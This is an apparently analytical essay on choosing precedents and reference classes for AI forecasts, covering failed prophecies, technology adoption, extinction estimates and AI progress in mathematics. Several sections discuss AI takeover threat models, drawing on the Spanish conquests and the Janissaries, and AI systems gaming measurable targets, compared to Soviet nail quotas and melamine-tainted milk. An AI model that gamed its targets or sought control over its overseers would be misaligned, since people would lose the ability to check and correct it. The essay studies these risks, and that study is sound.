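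Critics soon argued that Ham's objection would also undermine other fields. Why Evolution Is True's *Ken Ham vs. Dawkins* (2015) argues that it would undermine geology and cast doubt on whether Caesar and Napoleon existed. Skepticblog's *Observational vs historical bunk* (2014) adds astronomy, because the light from distant objects left them long ago. In a debate with Ham, the science educator Bill Nye compared historical science to the detective work on the television series *CSI*, according to Physics Today's *Creationist Ken Ham charges science has been hijacked by secularists*. Nye also mentioned core samples with more than 680,000 yearly layers, which would require over a hundred winters a year if the Earth were 6,000 years old.

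The laboratory science that Ham accepts is an even closer parallel to geology. An experiment is already in the past by the time anyone reads about it, and anyone who expects the same result next time assumes, as geologists do, that the laws of nature are constant.

Creationists reply that they have a witness. Kids Answers' *What Is Science?* says the best way to reconstruct the past is to rely on an accurate eyewitness, and that the Bible records the testimony of God, who cannot lie. This states a difference between the Bible and geology, but the claim that a truthful witness stands behind an ancient text is itself a claim about the past. Patheos' *Historical vs. Observational Theology* points out that Ham's favorite question, "Were you there?", applies just as well to people who quote the Bible. Another Patheos post puts the question to someone who says the Gospel writers saw Jesus die.

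A milder version of Ham's view is easier to defend. Mark Masthay, a chemist, agrees that people know less about the ancient past than about the present, because they can't repeat it or observe it directly. That would justify giving less weight to conclusions about the past, but not rejecting them.

Even the milder version may concede too much. Cleland (2001), in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, disputes the idea that historical research is inferior to experimental research. Her later summary for teachers, published by SERC (2012), bases this on an asymmetry in time. Past events usually leave many traces, and a few of them can be enough to show what happened. An asteroid impact, for instance, may leave a crater, melted rock and a layer of dust, but nobody can find traces of an impact that hasn't happened yet. This is a good reason to trust history more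 than prediction, but it doesn't help someone who wants to doubt only predictions about AI, because it applies equally to other predictions, such as forecasts of tomorrow's weather.

### The record of failed prophecies

In 2010 a user of the forum LessWrong called taw asked why AI should be exempt from the outside view. People have often believed that a new world, good or evil, was coming, and taw put the success rate of such beliefs at 0%. Many LessWrong readers expected a singularity, a transformation of the world by machines far more intelligent than people, and taw thought this belief belonged in the same class. Readers who disagreed could look for a convincing reference class in which a singularity was probable. Otherwise they had to accept a very low probability or explain why the outside view would fail exactly where people had poor data but trusted their predictions anyway.

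The charge of collapse rests on comparing AI forecasts with predictions that people already accept. taw instead compared them with old prophecies that nearly everyone dismisses, so believers in a singularity had to explain what made theirs better.

One commenter answered that people who expected the world to stay as it was had also been wrong, and in the last century faster and faster. Someone else replied that a person who doubts a particular singularity needn't expect everything to stay the same. That is correct, so the failure of one extreme prediction doesn't support the other. But taw's record doesn't justify a probability of zero either. After fifty failures and no successes, the rule of succession gives the next prophecy a chance of 1/52, or about 2%, and even that estimate depends on treating a forecast about AI as one more case in the same series.

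Yudkowsky objected mainly to using the outside view to end the discussion. He called such moves conversation halters, and said that crying "Outside View!" is justified only when there is good evidence that further arguments won't help. There was such evidence in a study of Japanese students, who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They also said they had finished similar tasks one day before the deadline in the past. More details about their plans would have added little, because each essay was much like the last. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing balls from a single barrel. He saw no similar evidence that a forecaster should stop thinking after putting AI in a class with religious prophecies.

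Yudkowsky also complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with its own and nobody can win. Hanson compared advanced AI to the beginnings of farming and industry, while taw compared it to the apocalypse. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design, which suggest that people who expect things to go on as before will look foolish. But he thought AI was too different from all of these examples, including his own, and preferred to reason from causes.

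In a later argument over Holden Karnofsky's comparison of AI with Google Maps, Yudkowsky gave a test for spotting the game. A reference class is suspect if the new case differs from its members more than they differ from each other. The test is useful because anyone can apply it to any class, whichever conclusion the class favors. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky was playing the game too, by putting AI in the class of things best understood by studying the details and ignoring the record of similar things. This objection is strong against causal reasoning that nobody checks against experience, but weaker if others can inspect each step of the reasoning.

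People can also give reasons for preferring one reference class to another. *Multitudinous outside views* argues that every reference class depends on a model of the world, and gives the example of predicting how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. One could look at North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68, at his brother, father and grandfather, who died at 46, 70 and 82, or at dictators of small countries. Each choice implies a view about what is likely to kill him, which people can investigate. The post recommends consulting several models instead of picking one class.

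### Toasters and chimpanzees

Barnett complained in 2024 that people worried about AI readily explain what is wrong with comparing it to a toaster or Google Maps, but don't examine their own analogies as strictly. Barnett's main example comes from a podcast on which the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. On the same podcast, Cotra rejected the comparison with Google Maps because programmers decided what Google Maps should do and coded it, whereas nobody designs AI systems that way.

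One commenter defended this by asking whether anyone had ever accepted all analogies rather than only the relevant ones. On this view, a person who says that analogies are often misleading may only be asking others to check a particular one. The commenter also thought the podcast had handled this well, because the host raised the idea of AI as a tool after Cotra mentioned the chimpanzee. The commenter added that the chimpanzee analogy was a useful answer to people who assume that AI will turn out well if developers treat it like a well-raised child. Barnett replied that well-informed optimists don't think of AI as Google Maps, so the podcast had argued against a weak opposing view. He granted that the chimpanzee analogy shows that an AI system could turn on people, but not that this is likely.

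The commenter is right that rejecting some analogies and keeping others isn't in itself a double standard. We can check for one by applying Cotra's reason for rejecting the Google Maps analogy to the chimpanzee analogy. Developers don't write an AI system's behavior line by line, but they do train it on human writing and adjust it until it behaves as they want. Nobody makes chimpanzees that way. So if a difference in how things are made counts against the Google Maps analogy, it also counts against the chimpanzee analogy.

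Cotra's defenders could answer that the difference matters more for the Google Maps comparison than for the chimpanzee one. People trust Google Maps because its makers chose what it does, so that comparison fails if nobody chooses AI's behavior in the same way. The chimpanzee only illustrates that early good behavior may not last, which can be true however a creature came about. This is a good answer if the conclusion is that AI might be dangerous. But an estimate of how likely that is would have to include animals that stay friendly, such as the golden retriever Barnett suggests. People have bred dogs for their behavior over many generations, which is arguably closer to training an AI system than anything in the chimpanzee's history.

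### What a principled line needs

These disputes suggest three requirements for anyone who wants to doubt predictions about AI while trusting other predictions. First, the doubter has to state a difference between AI and the cases they still accept. Second, they need a reason to think this difference affects the predicted outcome. Van Fraassen's difference, the limits of human eyesight, affects what people can check but not whether viruses exist. Third, the doubter has to apply the reason equally to welcome and unwelcome precedents, which Ham fails to do when he exempts the Bible.

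Equal application is the easiest requirement to break without noticing, because people look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike. Suppose there are ten reassuring precedents and ten alarming ones, all equally good. A worried forecaster examines the reassuring ones more closely and finds a disqualifying difference in eight of them, but in only two of the alarming ones. That leaves two reassuring cases and eight alarming ones, so the rule of succession gives a 9/12, or 75%, chance of a bad outcome. If the forecaster had been equally strict with both groups, two of each would have remained and the estimate would have been 50%. An optimist who did the reverse would get 25%.

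A person can check for this by imagining that the precedent had turned out the other way. For example, some people say that AI is too different for the mistaken automation fears of the 1960s to matter. If they would have cited the 1960s as a warning had mass unemployment followed, the difference isn't their real reason for dismissing the precedent. Similarly, an optimist who rejects the chimpanzee as a precedent can ask whether they would accept it if chimpanzees stayed gentle all their lives.

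A doubt can meet all three requirements and still be wrong. The philosopher Derek Turner once predicted that scientists would probably never learn what color dinosaurs were. He reasoned that scientists can learn about the past only from what survives, and fossils preserve bones much better than colors. This reason applied equally to every proposed color, but he didn't doubt paleontology in general. Then Jakob Vinther looked at fossil feathers through an electron microscope and saw millions of sausage-shaped structures. His Scientific American article *Fossil Pigments Reveal the True Colors of Dinosaurs* recalls his supervisor replying that researchers had known about such structures for decades and had identified them as bacteria. Vinther argued that they were melanosomes, the parts of cells that contain pigment, and scientists began using them to infer colors. Turner (2015), in *A second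 look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, returned to the question in light of such findings. The Scientist's *Debate on dinosaur colors persists after 15 years* reports that researchers still disagree about the method. But because Turner had given a specific reason for his doubt, researchers knew what kind of evidence would count against it.

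## Selective rejection applied to disputed precedents

Researchers could test Turner's doubt about dinosaur colors because he had said what he thought fossils lacked. Someone who rejects a precedent about AI can be just as specific by asking four questions about it:

1. Which outcome is the forecaster using it to predict?
2. What produced that outcome in the past case?
3. Does the stated difference between that case and AI affect what produced it?
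4. Would the person who states the difference let it count against a precedent they like?

### The slow spread of earlier technologies

Factories took decades to move from steam power to electricity. Owners who only swapped a steam engine for one large electric motor gained little, and the main benefits came once they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's large effects on the economy will also take decades. They distinguish AI methods, the applications that companies build from them, and the adoption of those applications, and argue that each happens on its own timescale. Narayanan's slides of the same title give as examples language models, code editors that use them, and people who make simple apps with AI.

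The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative users, but that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. The project considers AI companies, the government and the military the most important users.

The two sides are partly predicting different outcomes, and figures on AI use support each side's prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Most used it infrequently, so it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labor productivity by less than one percentage point. Many people had started using AI, but it had changed little of their work, much as the first electric motors did little for factories. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only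 a few minutes a week on Amazon. It also expects the hours to rise quickly.

Adoption inside AI companies is much faster. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites OpenAI's figures for the tenth of its researchers who use AI most. Their use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day in early summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

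Whether a precedent applies to AI also depends on what slowed the earlier technology down. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and a major reason was safety. For example, the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project answers that a hospital had to buy such a tool, install it and train staff to use it, whereas a doctor can just open a chatbot. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions.

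The sepsis tool needed a hospital's approval, which was one cause of delay. Doctors can consult AI without that approval, so the tool is a poor guide to how soon they will do so. But errors could still go unnoticed, so the tool is still a good precedent for how soon hospitals will let AI make decisions without a doctor.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how fast companies could expand each round of testing. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and concludes that the real obstacle was the amount of data AI needs, which could fall. Needing less data would shorten training, but not necessarily the testing required to show that the cars are safe. If human drivers cause about one death per hundred million miles, a company's cars must drive about 300 million miles without a death for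 it to be 95% confident that they have a lower death rate.

Narayanan and Kapoor could be accused of treating price inconsistently. The study of generative AI also compared it with personal computers. AI reached 40% of US adults within two years of its first mass-market release, whereas computers reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor discount this comparison because people used AI for few hours and because a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot. But electric motors also cost far more than access to a chatbot, so if price weakens the comparison with computers as evidence that AI adoption is fast, it also weakens electricity as a precedent for slow adoption. They could reply that the main cost of electricity was reorganizing the factory, which is a good answer if businesses have to reorganize as much for AI.

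The AI Futures Project's favorite precedent is early March 2020, when some people dismissed the risk of a COVID pandemic because most alarming scenarios don't happen, while others extrapolated the growth in cases and were right. The AI Futures Project defends choosing this example over failed alarms, such as the 1910 panic about Halley's Comet, by saying that it wants people to use every tool they have instead of treating uncertainty as safety. A stronger defense is that people in 2020 could count the cases and knew how the virus spread, whereas people in 1910 feared poisonous gas in the comet's tail without any evidence that it could reach them through the atmosphere. COVID is therefore a better precedent for forecasts that extend a measured trend than for forecasts about what a superintelligence would want.

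### Conquerors and quotas

James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) pairs thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong with historical or biological cases where a similar pattern did serious harm. Miller wrote it with extensive help from AI. It contains dozens of examples, but anyone can now produce a long list of precedents for almost any conclusion, so their number proves little and the individual cases matter more.

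A more capable system might take control of a larger society. Francisco Pizarro and only a few hundred Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa and brought down an empire of millions. Miller infers that a small but superior system would need to seize only a few levers of power. Miller also mentions a civil war and the disease that had already weakened the population. Likewise, Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs with help from peoples who resented their rule.

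A skeptic could object that software doesn't carry smallpox. This weakens the precedent, because disease helped the Spaniards win, but an AI system could still exploit divisions and find allies as they did. A more serious objection is that the Spaniards came to conquer and take gold. Whether an AI system would want power is one of the main points in dispute, so the conquest supports only a prediction about what might happen if a more capable system did want control.

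Miller has a better precedent for systems that people train to be loyal. The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families, raised them in barracks and made them into the Janissaries, an infantry corps that owed everything to the court. The corps stayed loyal for generations, but later killed a reforming sultan and blocked military reforms. This case is relevant to what a trained force comes to want, though the Janissaries changed over centuries as they acquired wealth and connections in the city. A forecaster would have to say what would change AI systems in a similar way.

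Miller's precedent of the conquests and AgentMa's precedent that rulers have controlled coerced populations for millennia both fit the rule that the side with more power usually prevails, even though they seem to support opposite conclusions. Someone who says that a superintelligence would be more powerful than people can reject AgentMa's precedent and keep Miller's without a double standard, because power produced the outcome in both. They still need evidence that AI systems would have more power than the people and other machines guarding them.

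We can't tell from Miller's list how often small forces win, because it leaves out most of those that lost. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico. Some of the winners on the list also lost power later. A coalition eventually defeated Napoleon, and a sultan destroyed the Janissaries in 1826.

Another of Miller's risks is that AI systems will pursue a measurable target instead of what people want. When Soviet planners set quotas for nails by weight, factories made a few huge, useless nails. In China, buyers estimated the protein in milk from its nitrogen, so suppliers watered the milk down and added melamine, an industrial chemical that is two-thirds nitrogen by weight. Laboratories multiply the nitrogen in milk by about 6.4 to estimate its protein, so each gram of melamine registered as more than four grams of protein. Infants who drank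 the milk suffered kidney damage, and some died.

These outcomes occurred because people were rewarded for raising a number, which was easier than improving the thing it stood for. AI systems don't work for money, but that difference doesn't affect this cause, because developers also train models by rewarding measurable results. So these cases are good precedents for AI systems gaming their targets.

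Cases like the melamine one are weaker precedents for a catastrophe, because people eventually found the melamine and punished the suppliers. Miller also needs the premise that a superintelligence could keep people from noticing or from stopping it. Targets also sometimes work. In the campaign against smallpox, health officials counted cases, paid rewards for reporting new ones, and sent teams to check the reports, and the disease disappeared. A forecaster who counts melamine as a precedent should count smallpox too, and ask whether people will be able to check an AI system's results as well as those teams checked reports of smallpox.

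### From many precedents to a probability

A forecaster can partly correct for a one-sided list by counting the cases in which nothing went wrong. Freitas-Groff (2023) tried this for several reference classes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, calling the result a rough, non-academic exercise. The table shows the estimates for human extinction within fifty years.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
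|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable species appeared | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Incidents involving AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Combined | 3.8% | 0.03% |

Each class contains several estimates, which Freitas-Groff weighted by plausibility and averaged in two ways. An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, while a geometric mean gives low ones much more influence. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, and their geometric mean is 0.1%. With the same classes and weights, the combined risk is 3.8% using arithmetic means and 0.03% using geometric means. The entry for AI incidents must contain a mistake, because its geometric mean is higher than the highest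 estimate in that class, 0.10%.

The estimate for inventions depends on how many count as threatening. Freitas-Groff used a variant of the rule of succession that puts the chance of extinction at 0.5/(*n* + 1) after *n* inventions without one. Seven inventions give about 6%, and eighty give about 0.6%.

The estimates for species, to which Freitas-Groff gave the most weight, depend even more on which species the class includes. About half the species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) died out soon after humans arrived. But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows they haven't caused any extinctions. Averaging the human rate over all eight species of great ape lowers it to 6.25%, and averaging it over 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.11%.

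Whether the other apes belong in the class depends on what caused the extinctions. If any large advantage in intelligence is enough, they belong, and their harmless record is reassuring. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. But if extinctions require abilities that only humans have, such as planning hunts and passing on techniques, chimpanzees are no more relevant than mice. The relevance of the human precedent then depends on whether advanced AI will have those abilities.

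Freitas-Groff also estimated that AI would eventually control 5% to 60% of the resources now available to people, with means of about 16% to 26%. The estimates are based on cases such as the share of land that humans use and the power of governments and corporations. On this evidence, AI is much more likely to control a large share of these resources than to kill everyone.

Freitas-Groff thinks "reference-class tennis" is still informative because it shows which classes someone has to rely on to reach a high or low figure. The more someone worries about extinction, the more they have to rely on what humans did to other animals. This helps a little, because people can then argue about that comparison instead of the final number.

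One commenter on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* objected that AGI would be unprecedented because it would threaten all carbon-based life, perhaps by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its machinery from corroding. But whether AGI would threaten all life is the question in dispute, so assuming that it would can't be a reason to set aside evidence on that question. Such a threat also isn't entirely unprecedented. Miller's catalogue includes cyanobacteria, microbes that filled the atmosphere with oxygen and poisoned much of the life at the time.

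### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

The most recent disputed precedent comes from AI. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its progress in mathematics. In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

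Patel thinks AI did so well because it is extremely persistent, can connect ideas from many fields, and can check its answers in mathematics. The same strengths may help in AI research. According to Patel, researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier, because they already had most of the ideas. This is a single example judged in hindsight, but Patel also helped run a study of progress in models' initial training on text between 2019 and 2026. It found that better data contributed more than better designs, and that the data had improved mainly through filtering and artificial examples, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

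Toby Ord has pointed out an important difference between proving theorems and doing mathematics, and sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields to study. Patel answers that this matters less for AI research, because mathematicians want to understand things, whereas AI companies want better models and have made great progress without much new theory. This is a reasonable defense of the precedent, because it shows that the difference doesn't affect the outcome Patel is predicting.

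A more serious difference is in how success is measured. A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that before AI can improve a measure of progress, someone has to define one that it can't game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, proposes several, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how many open mathematics problems it solves, and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. These are useful, but a checked proof is better than any of them because it is what the mathematician wanted. A model that predicts text better may still be no better at the work people need. Anyone who expects fast progress because AI is good at raising measurable scores should also take seriously the story of Soviet factories that met their quotas with useless nails.

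Checking a result in AI research also costs more than checking a proof. If checking a proof costs ten cents and testing a new training method costs $1,000, a system with $10,000 could check 100,000 proofs but test only ten training methods. The precedent is strongest for research problems that small, cheap experiments can settle.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about what happens after AI automates research. In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI would set off an intelligence explosion in the next three years. Such an explosion would require self-improvement to continue for many orders of magnitude on a fixed supply of computing power. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Both thought a serious plan was needed even at the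 lower figure.

Mathematics can't settle this disagreement because it has no such feedback loop. Solving a Millennium Prize problem doesn't make an AI system better at solving the next one. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is more relevant, but it covers only the beginning of the process Kokotajlo expects.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, ten years after Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field. These dates are for different outcomes, so they conflict less than they seem to. An AI system could match the best surgeons and engineers years before there were enough robots to do their work. An earlier podcast with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which depended on changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. The Industrial Revolution is a good precedent for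 an outcome that needs changes across the economy, but not for whether a model can improve its own training.

Patel also limits the precedent, remarking that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as a video editor. So Patel's forecast for every field depends on automated research producing systems that learn as flexibly as people do, and doesn't follow from mathematics alone. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by next year, which may provide some evidence about this. If AI needs far more practice than people do, that will count against flexible learning, even if it wins.

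### Views of technological history

Even people who answer all four questions carefully may disagree because they see the history of technology differently. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that this is the main reason people disagree about whether AI will transform society. It calls those who expect a transformation transformationalists and those who don't skeptics. Strong transformationalists consider it inevitable, while weak ones consider it only likely. The paper traces the disagreement to three issues: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people should try to predict, and what path technology follows in the long run.

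People's views of how technology develops over the long run can affect what they count as evidence about AI. Individual technologies usually improve quickly and then level off, and a skeptic may expect AI to do the same. Ray Kurzweil accepts this pattern but argues that a faster technology replaces each one that levels off, so overall progress keeps accelerating. If language models stopped improving, the skeptic would take it as confirmation, while Kurzweil would consider it the usual pause before the next technology.

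The historian Henry Adams made an argument like Kurzweil's before computers existed. In 1904 he noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration, which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". Coal output had doubled because people were building railways and factories, and Adams had no evidence that thought depended on anything similar. His example shows why a forecaster needs to say what has been driving a trend before extending it to something new, though it doesn't refute today's forecasts of acceleration, which use measurements of AI systems.

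Fisher and Severini are right that technical knowledge alone won't settle these questions. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most influential AI researchers, has attributed his worry partly to being "mildly depressed". But Fisher and Severini may underestimate how much evidence can help. Within a few months, Patel changed a forecast by years after seeing AI's results in mathematics, and Erdil and Kokotajlo traced most of their disagreement to a specific claim about how research works.

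Experts may also disagree simply because some know less about AI safety research than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with this research were the least worried about a catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may have persuaded some experts, or those who were already worried may have been more likely to read them.

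### What is left to judgment

The four questions narrow each dispute without ending it.

| Precedent | What the questions settle | What still takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption of electricity | It is relevant to when most businesses will profit from AI, but not to how fast AI companies adopt their own systems | How much fast adoption by a few companies will change everything else |
| Spanish conquests | They suggest what a more capable system could do if it wanted control, but not whether it would want it | Whether AI systems or the people guarding them would have the advantage |
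| Nail quotas and melamine | People should expect AI to game a target when doing so is easier than meeting its purpose | Whether they would notice and correct the problem in time |
| Extinctions after humans arrived | Other apes belong in the class only if they share what made humans so destructive | Which human abilities caused the extinctions, and whether AI will have them |
| AI's advance in mathematics | It supports fast progress on research problems with cheap, reliable tests | How much AI research is like that, and how long the progress can feed on itself |
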